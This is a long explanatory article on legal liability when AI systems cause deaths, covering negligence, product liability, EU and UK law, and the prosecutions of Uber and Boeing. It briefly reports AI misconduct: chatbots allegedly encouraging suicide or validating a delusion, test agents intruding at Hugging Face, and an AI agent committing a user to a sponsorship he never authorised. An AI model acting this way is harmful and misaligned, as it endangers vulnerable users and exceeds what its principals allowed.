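In the worked example of the triage tool, employing doctors to check doubtful rankings would have saved 15 lives a year. That precaution concerns how the tool is run, so a jury told to compare designs might not know how to assess it. Ramakrishnan objects more generally that product liability directs jurors to the finished product, when the real failure may lie in how people tested, released or monitored it. Some judges already distinguish between a product and the way a company runs it. In February 2025 a federal magistrate judge dismissed a product claim against YouTube and TikTok, partly because content moderation processes fall outside product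 liability, as the law firm Dechert reports.

### Did the defect cause the death?

The family has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the defect more likely than not caused the death. This is easy in some cases, such as Choi's example of a fully autonomous car that drives into a highway barrier. In the triage case, the family would have to show that a correct ranking would have led to surgery in time, and the developer would blame the nurse or the crowding.

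In a negligence claim, the victim's family must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its tool, caused the death. If the developer skipped a month of testing, the family must show that the testing would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the tool back. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace a particular error through the inside of a model, and he treats it as a reason for strict liability.

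Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the proof of causation when strict proof would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. They did so for people with cancer caused by asbestos, who could not show which company's fibres had made them ill. In failure-to-warn cases, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Under that approach, strong evidence that the developer tested badly would also help the family prove causation.

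Suicides are harder cases because they usually have more than one possible cause. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI alleges that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. In the Florida State cases, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts can excuse a defendant when a later event, such as another person's crime, was too remote to foresee. Choi is much more doubtful that an unpredictable model might itself count as such an event, since the developer is responsible for releasing something so volatile without proper controls.

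Developers seem to have noticed the danger in that argument, since a company that admitted to releasing a model it could not control would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release, including tests on users' mental health.

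### Free speech and Section 230

Two American defences could end a case before a jury hears it. One is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The defendants in *Garcia* relied on it, but Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism quotes her (an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots). She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, which leaves the question open. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting is now arguing that the amendment cannot shield the company. This defence threatens families' cases more than the dispute over products does. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, families can still sue for negligence, but constitutional protection for its words could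 defeat that claim too.

The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. People defamed in a Facebook post, for example, usually have to sue whoever wrote it. A chatbot writes its own answers, and Choi reports substantial doubts that the section covers them. Plaintiffs also argue that a chatbot's humanlike manner, its memory and its efforts to keep users talking are design choices that the section doesn't cover, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

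Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 immunity because their users write the content, but they have still had trouble keeping it. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected their Section 230 arguments in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. Getting past Section 230 doesn't guarantee a trial everywhere. Mondaq reports that a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction because product liability there requires physical injury, a requirement that families suing over a death can meet.

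### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would base AI liability mainly on negligence, with product liability as a possible supplement. His most practical reason is that product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. It would not apply if thieves stole a poorly guarded model and used it to kill people, or if a developer gave a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking who worked there. It also would not apply to a model the developer uses only internally. Negligence can cover all of these cases, because people have a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm.

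The Hugging Face incident appears to fall into this gap, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test and had sold nothing to Hugging Face. Sacks and Khan both cited product liability in the debate that followed, but if Ramakrishnan is right, it would not have covered the incident.

Families who sue for negligence must still prove that the developer was careless, and the standards for judging that are unsettled. Choi points out that engineers have long disputed them even for ordinary software. He suggests that courts might judge AI developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors. Ramakrishnan adds that families may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many of the people who understand these models used to work for the leading developers and may still have friends there or own shares in them.

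Ramakrishnan's remedy is to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. In many states, if a product fails in a way that ordinarily happens only when something is wrong with it, a jury may infer a defect from the failure itself. The same reasoning applies to Lior's example of a driverless car that runs a red light. Ramakrishnan wants judges to allow the inference in negligence cases about AI. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the family could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for either side.

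He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or others. A chatbot would malfunction under either definition if it urged someone to commit suicide, or if it agreed with a deluded man that his mother was plotting to kill him.

The doctrine would help less in the case of the woman in the waiting room. Any triage tool will sometimes rank a patient wrongly, as any nurse will, so one bad ranking does not prove that anybody was careless. Her family would probably need the tool's record across many patients, which the developer and the hospital hold.

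For chatbot deaths, though, the proposal could strengthen deterrence considerably. Negligence loses its advantage over strict liability if too few families can prove carelessness, and a rule that gets more families to a jury would help preserve that advantage.

Under strict liability, families would not have to prove fault. Ramakrishnan opposes it as a general rule for AI, partly because developers cannot charge for all the good their models do, but is more open to a narrow form limited to behaviour as bad as validating a user's obvious psychosis. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

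Ramakrishnan also thinks that any form of liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers, because thorough testing creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can later use to show that the developer knew of the risk. In his example, a developer can either run a model on its own servers and keep logs, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing makes misuse easier, but it also makes it harder for a victim to prove which model the attacker used. The developer therefore gains by choosing the more dangerous option under both strict liability and negligence, though under negligence a court might also find that choice careless. He concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation that makes developers investigate risks they might prefer not to know about.

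### Europe's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American judges are still deciding case by case. It updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new law, Directive 2024/2853, into their national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older products.

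The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies in the course of business. The status of chatbots could still be disputed, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its health column, which mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company sued over bad medical advice will probably cite that case.

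A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not depend on what the buyer expected, so it avoids the problem with the fertilizer. The court must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

The directive's largest changes concern proof. If the woman had died in Lyon, her family would first have to present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the tool was defective. It would also presume a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused her death during normal use. The malfunction rule is close to the doctrine that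 Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt.

Once the family has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the death if the death is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would have to produce evidence about its own model.

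Developers also stay responsible after the sale. Under the old rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. A developer can no longer use that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This gives developers a continuing reason to repair software that changes every few weeks.

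The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, though other laws may. National law still decides how much a bereaved family receives, so the directive makes cases easier to win but does not increase the compensation for a death. A developer is still not liable if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, although states may remove it for particular kinds of product.

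### Proposals for more

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to accompany this law. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against people who use AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

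On 22 October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president split in the European Parliament over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, speaking for the Socialists, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

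Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses the gap that Ramakrishnan found in American law. The new product directive does not apply to a system that was never put on the market, so it would not cover harm from a model that escapes during a test. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The centre-right is not united against the idea. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, lists the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

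In September 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the dispute over the word "product" across the United States by classifying AI systems as products. It would also create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about safety. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could bring these claims. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid this liability.

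Congress has been slow to pass laws specific to AI. In 2026 Axios still described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal one. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios there was "complete political gridlock in Washington" and that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could serve much of the same purpose in the meantime. By December 2026 the families suing OpenAI over deaths had taken their cases to court in San Francisco (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). One parent is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose son Mathias died at 15.

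## Who pays: the developer, the deployer, the professional or the user?

The family of the woman in the waiting room could sue the developer, the hospital and the nurse in the same case. The family gets the same money whichever of them pays, but who pays matters a great deal for deterrence, because each can do different things to protect the next patient with a torn aorta, at very different costs.

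### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if another party behaved worse.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the triage tool, and its weakness with torn aortas kills four patients a year across all of them. The developer could remove the weakness by spending $1m a year on extra testing and retraining. Alternatively, each hospital could pay $150,000 a year for a doctor to recheck everyone with chest or back pain, for a total of $30m a year. Either precaution would prevent all four deaths, a yearly loss of $52m at the $13m per life assumed earlier, but the developer's would cost a thirtieth as much.

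If the hospitals bear the full loss, each expects to pay for one death every 50 years, or an average of $260,000 a year. Each would hire the doctor, and together they would spend $30m on a problem the developer could fix for $1m. The result is worse if a death costs the defendant only $2.5m on average, as in the earlier example. Each hospital would then expect to lose $50,000 a year and would do nothing, while a developer facing all the claims would expect to lose $10m a year and would fix the tool.

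Bargaining between hospitals and developers complicates the question of who should pay. Even if only the hospitals were liable, each could offer the developer $10,000 towards the repair, and everyone would be better off. But a hospital may not know that the weakness exists, and each would rather the others paid. When nobody can tell who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi would make liable the party best able to find that avoider and pay it to act.

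Who pays also depends on what went wrong. Only the developer can retrain the model. The hospital is better placed to notice that the tool does badly on its patients, and a nurse can catch an obviously absurd ranking. American juries can often split the blame by percentage, although in some states the family can collect the full damages from one defendant.

### Following the tool or overriding it

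Under malpractice law, the branch of negligence law that covers professionals, courts compare a clinician with a competent colleague. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard to doctors who use AI in a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. A doctor who gives the standard treatment is generally not liable, even if she ignored a tool that correctly recommended something else. If she departs from standard treatment on the tool's advice and the patient is harmed, she may be liable. Her safest course is therefore to use the tool only to confirm what she already planned to do, which wastes much of its value. That would change if using AI became part of standard care.

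Jurors may look more favorably on doctors who follow advice from AI. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor received advice from an AI system. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favorably than those who rejected it, but they did not similarly favor doctors who rejected advice to provide unusual care.

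In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. About 56% did so when no AI was involved, and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

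A clinician who read both studies would conclude that disagreeing with the tool is legally risky. That could discourage the triage nurse from questioning an odd ranking, which is one of the least expensive safeguards available. However, the participants judged short written cases on their own, while real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury.

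Clinicians also often have no practical way to catch the error. *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, gives the example of an algorithm that misses papilledema, a swelling at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. An emergency doctor would struggle to diagnose it without an eye specialist. The article objects that inquiries into liability often consider only the doctor or driver, and warns that professionals will avoid AI if they alone must pay for its fatal errors. It proposes spreading liability among all the parties involved and having insurers test new algorithms before anyone uses them.

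### The hospital and its contract

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing a tool carelessly or ignoring signs that the tool has stopped working well. Deployers outside medicine can also be held to what their systems tell people. In a small Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether or not a chatbot had produced it (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*).

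The hospital might expect to recover its losses from the developer, but the contract may prevent that. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in *JAMA* how sellers of electronic health records used "hold harmless" clauses to pass liability to their customers, even for faults in the software. The sellers reasoned that a trained clinician stood between the software and the patient. Some contracts also include an indemnity, under which the family can still sue the developer but the hospital must reimburse it.

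A contract clause that shifts the loss from the developer to the hospital does little harm if the hospital understands the risk, because the hospital would demand a lower price for a dangerous tool and the developer would still lose money by leaving the flaw in place. But few hospitals can judge a model that well, since the developer holds the test results. The clause then removes much of the developer's reason to look for flaws. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, advised hospitals to bargain over these terms while the market is young and buyers still have some power.

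Mello and Guha also studied how courts have handled injuries involving software. They found so few decisions about AI that they had to include cases about ordinary programs. The cases involved faulty software for managing care, doctors who relied on wrong recommendations, and faulty programs inside devices such as surgical robots. Mello and Guha expected patients to have trouble proving that a complex model had a defective design. A few dozen court decisions can't show how often AI injures patients, because most claims settle or are never filed.

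### When federal approval blocks the claim

Federal law can remove the developer from the case altogether. Under the rule of pre-emption, it can displace state law, including the tort law on which most of these families rely. The leading medical case is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court ruled against them, eight to one, because Congress had barred states from adding to the safety requirements the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets for such devices, and the Court treated a jury's verdict as an added state requirement.

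Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured, but not the patients it helped. The FDA is supposed to weigh both. The manufacturer already has good reason to be careful if the FDA does this well. But if the FDA misses something, a dead patient's family can sue the manufacturer only for breaching the FDA's own requirements. Otherwise, the family has to sue the doctor or the hospital, neither of which designed the device.

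*Riegel* protects makers of devices that passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Court noted that this review took about 1,200 hours per application. Most medical AI takes a quicker route, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court held that this kind of clearance does not generally block injury claims. Some software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for its advice doesn't count as a device. So the triage developer probably could not rely on *Riegel*, but the maker of an AI-controlled heart implant might.

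### The suit against UnitedHealth

Pre-emption has already reshaped one of the most prominent American cases about AI and medical care. In spring 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Wendell Potter, a longstanding critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

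The family and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. The program compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient should need. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, built it, so the developer and the deployer belong to the same group.

UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide coverage. A statement in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) describes it as "a guide" that helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. Nobody has yet proved the allegations, including the widely repeated claim of a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this figure is the share of challenged denials that patients won. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and their cases may have been unusually strong. If both figures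 are right, the insurer had to reverse about two denials in every thousand, which is too few to deter it much.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including negligence and insurance bad faith, because the federal Medicare Act displaced them. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's own insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Tunheim also excused the patients from finishing a four-stage appeals process. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that no case could reach a court.

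The surviving claims are a weak way to make anyone pay for a death. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes the damages as the extra premiums customers paid for a service they did not get or, alternatively, their losses from the broken contract. Neither amount depends on the value of a life. An insurer could also avoid similar contract claims by rewording its promise without changing the program.

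The suit has been more successful at obtaining information. In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's aims, development and internal oversight, and on incentives for the staff who coordinate care, but not the source code. The order also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

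The case is not expected to be ready for trial until around 6 December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That order, issued in May, also set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to proceed as a class action. In September UnitedHealth won permission to amend its answer to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) recording that decision also required the two sides to propose new dates, so the trial could come later still.

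Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth's services, faces a similar suit. Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2025) that a federal judge in Kentucky let some of the legal claims continue because they largely concern whether the insurance contract permits the use of AI in reviewing insurance claims.

### The moral crumple zone

Potter reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, the staff were formally responsible for each recommendation but had very little freedom to change it.

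The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technological system and the company behind it. One example she published in 2019 is Air France Flight 447. Its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, returning control to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They lost control and the aircraft crashed. Public criticism focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

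The same pattern has appeared with cars. After an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018, only the safety operator behind the wheel was convicted. Haykel notes that Uber and Tesla escaped liability in most cases over their driving systems until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable.

Blaming the professional is a weak deterrent because she can do little to prevent the error. A triage nurse with 20 seconds per patient cannot recheck the tool's work, however much she fears a lawsuit. The developer has a reason to keep her in the process, because her approval makes the ranking look like her decision. Chen and Hua's surcharge on autonomous AI would encourage companies to leave more decisions to people. This could make the problem worse, because a company could avoid the surcharge by adding a person who has neither the time nor the information to disagree with the tool.

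Ordinary users can end up in a similar position. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. Yao proposes that courts use the log of such an exchange to find where the system departed from the task the person had authorised. If a professional acted on the AI's advice, as in the triage case, Yao would draw on the law on professional malpractice and misleading advice.

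### Britain names the company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before anyone dies. The government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company takes general responsibility for keeping the car's driving safe and legal. That company, the "authorised self-driving entity", may be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must have the money and competence for the role. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but is still responsible for things such as insurance.

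The person in the car can still be blamed for a crash, because the car can prompt them to take over, and their immunity ends once the time allowed for doing so runs out. Much therefore depends on whether regulators require a warning long enough for someone who has been watching a film. The government has aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI, does far less to divide the cost. Yao explains that it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, but leaves open how to split responsibility between them. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or were less at fault than someone else. In the triage case, the hospital and the developer could blame each other, as long as neither blamed the tool's autonomy.

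Autonomy can still help a defendant indirectly. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a system that chooses its own steps hides the foresight and intent that courts look for in developers, deployers and users. They propose treating the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. For example, its safeguards would help show whether those people took reasonable care. AB 316 allows courts to reason this way but does not require it.

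The British approach gives a clearer incentive because the authorised company knows it is responsible for the driving. It would be harder to apply in a hospital, because the developer of a triage tool does not control how many nurses are on duty or how long patients wait, whereas the maker of a driving system controls nearly everything the car does on the road. The approach also depends on a regulator approving each vehicle, and general-purpose chatbots are sold without any such approval.

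### Models that anyone can download

Both laws depend on there being a company that can be sued and can pay. There may not be one when the AI is built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, usually free. For example, a five-person start-up could download one, train it further on medical notes and sell it as a triage tool. The original developer may be in a country whose courts will not enforce an American judgment. The developer's licence probably disclaims all responsibility. That does not bind the patient, but the developer could still argue that the start-up's changes caused a patient's death. AB 316 applies to the start-up because it modified the system, but a single award could exceed everything the start-up owns.

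A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. Before then, it can test the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests more cheaply than anyone else. Afterwards, it cannot see how people use their copies, and it cannot repair or recall them. Users can also train away many of the safeguards. If the developer were liable for every later harm, it would have to pay for harms it cannot prevent, and since it may earn nothing from the copies, it might stop publishing weights. Hospitals would then have fewer open-weight models, which they can inspect and run without sending patient records to another company.

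Under the EU's new product directive, a company that builds exempt free software into a product it sells is still liable for the result. That puts the cost on the start-up, which may be unable to pay it. The hospital usually can, so Calabresi's fallback is useful here. A hospital that expects to pay for the tool's mistakes has good reason to demand test results and proof of insurance before it buys, and to refuse a seller that has neither. Someone who downloads a model at home and talks to it about suicide has no hospital to check the model first. The developer's best chance to prevent that copy from giving lethal advice is before it publishes the weights.

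## Can a company or its executives be prosecuted when an AI system kills?

A criminal case is harder for a developer to ignore than damages, which it can treat as a running cost and pay without the designers noticing. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a conviction condemns the company in public, while damages only move money between two parties. A court can also make a convicted company withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and supervise it while it builds a compliance programme. Courts in America and Britain generally won't enforce an insurance policy that covers a criminal fine, so the company has to pay the fine itself, and an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally.

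A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than a civil suit. A family suing for damages has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, but a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor also has to prove that a person acted with a guilty mind (mens rea). The law doesn't recognize a guilty mind in an AI system, so the prosecutor has to show that someone else had one.

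### Looking for a guilty mind

In the triage case, much would depend on who had read the test results. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice it. An executive who knew that the tool underrated the urgency of torn aortas and sold it without a warning might have been reckless. If nobody had read the results, a prosecutor could allege negligence at most, and criminal negligence requires far worse carelessness than civil negligence does.

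*Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) argues that AI makes even that charge harder to prove. Developers know that any system will sometimes fail, but they often can't foresee how. Some activities, such as driving, always carry a general risk, so a developer's knowledge that accidents happen proves little. Many people also share responsibility for the system, and perhaps none of them controlled the part that failed. Giannini and Kwik don't think constant human monitoring is the solution, because people are bad at it and it removes much of the point of automation.

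Lawyers have had the same argument over the intrusion at Hugging Face. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not bring a charge under the statute as it stands. The attorney Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do.

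Kajunju's argument could apply to deaths as well. A chatbot company may not have foreseen the first suicide, but after several it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee another. Carmakers also know that people will die in their cars, though, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of a particular danger and had no good reason to leave it in place.

### From an employee's crime to the company's

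American federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a company once an employee has committed a crime. The company is liable for crimes employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court even let the jury combine what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew.

But prosecutors usually bring homicide charges under state law, and many states hold a company liable only if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. Such cases can succeed, as in 2020, when the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. PG&E, which had annual revenue of about $17bn, was fined about $3.5m.

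The English rule is narrower than the federal one. Slabe explains that under the English rule, a company can be convicted only if the person who acted was a senior manager acting within their authority, and that the rule used to be even narrower. Prosecutors once had to prove the guilt of someone so senior that a court could treat that person's mind as the company's own. Their case against P&O European Ferries, over a capsized ferry on which 193 people died, collapsed in 1990 because they could not do this.

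Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company is guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The jury can consider whether the company's culture encouraged the failure. This offence suits an AI death much better, since a prosecutor could point to the lack of any testing plan without explaining why the model made its mistake. The court can order the company to fix the problem and publicise its conviction. But most convicted companies have been small or medium-sized, because their directors tend to be close to the work that killed someone. Courts also can't convict individuals under the Act, though prosecutors can charge them separately with gross negligence manslaughter.

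### Executives who didn't know

Under one American doctrine, executives can be convicted of a crime they neither took part in nor knew about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled products. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with a rat-infested warehouse. Park had delegated the problem to others but had the authority to correct it. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

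Park was fined a total of $250, but the doctrine has since led to harsher penalties. A subsidiary of the medical device company Synthes promoted a bone cement for spinal operations without approval, and three patients died on the operating table. Four executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under the doctrine and went to prison for five to nine months. Synthes also had to sell the subsidiary.

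These cases arose under the federal food and drug statute, which also covers medical devices. If the triage tool counted as a device and its labelling was misleading, the developer's chief executive might be prosecuted even if she never saw the test results. The *Park* doctrine therefore gives executives a reason to ask questions, whereas they can benefit from not asking if prosecutors must prove recklessness. But the doctrine doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, and the basic offence carries at most a year in prison.

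### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was wheeling a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, some way from the nearest crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit her at about 39 miles an hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television programme on her phone.

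The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between that, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent, but it waited one second before acting because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms.

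Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during tests so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. Finding these faults did not require looking inside a neural network, because people at Uber had chosen the delay and disabled the emergency braking.

The investigators also criticized Uber. Its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It seldom checked recordings of its operators, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. According to The Information, Robbie Miller, a manager, had emailed executives days before Herzberg died to warn them about the cars' frequent collisions and operators' poor performance.

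In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor handling the case, announced in a short letter that she had found no basis for charging Uber, but she did not explain why. The federal investigators published their findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later, so she decided without their final report. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

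Uber still changed a great deal. It stopped all testing on public roads, settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks and closed its Arizona operation. When it resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December, each car had two operators and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber also dropped the one-second delay. In December 2020 it agreed to hand its whole self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and to invest $400m in Aurora. The unit had been losing large sums, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

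Uber made most of its safety changes while it could still have faced charges. But Arizona's governor had also suspended its testing, and newspapers around the world covered the crash. This makes it hard to attribute much of the change to criminal law, especially since the only person punished had not designed any of the system.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Prosecutors pursued Boeing over two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

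In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It alleged that two of the company's technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, and that pilots' manuals didn't mention it as a result. The department did not charge Boeing over the decision to let one sensor control MCAS. Boeing avoided trial by agreeing to pay $2.5bn. Most of that was compensation for airlines, $500m was for the families, and $243.6m was the criminal penalty.

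Boeing repaired the design before it reached the criminal agreement, which dealt mainly with preventing fraud on regulators. The FAA had grounded the aircraft for 20 months and would not let it fly again until MCAS compared readings from two sensors and pilots could overpower it.

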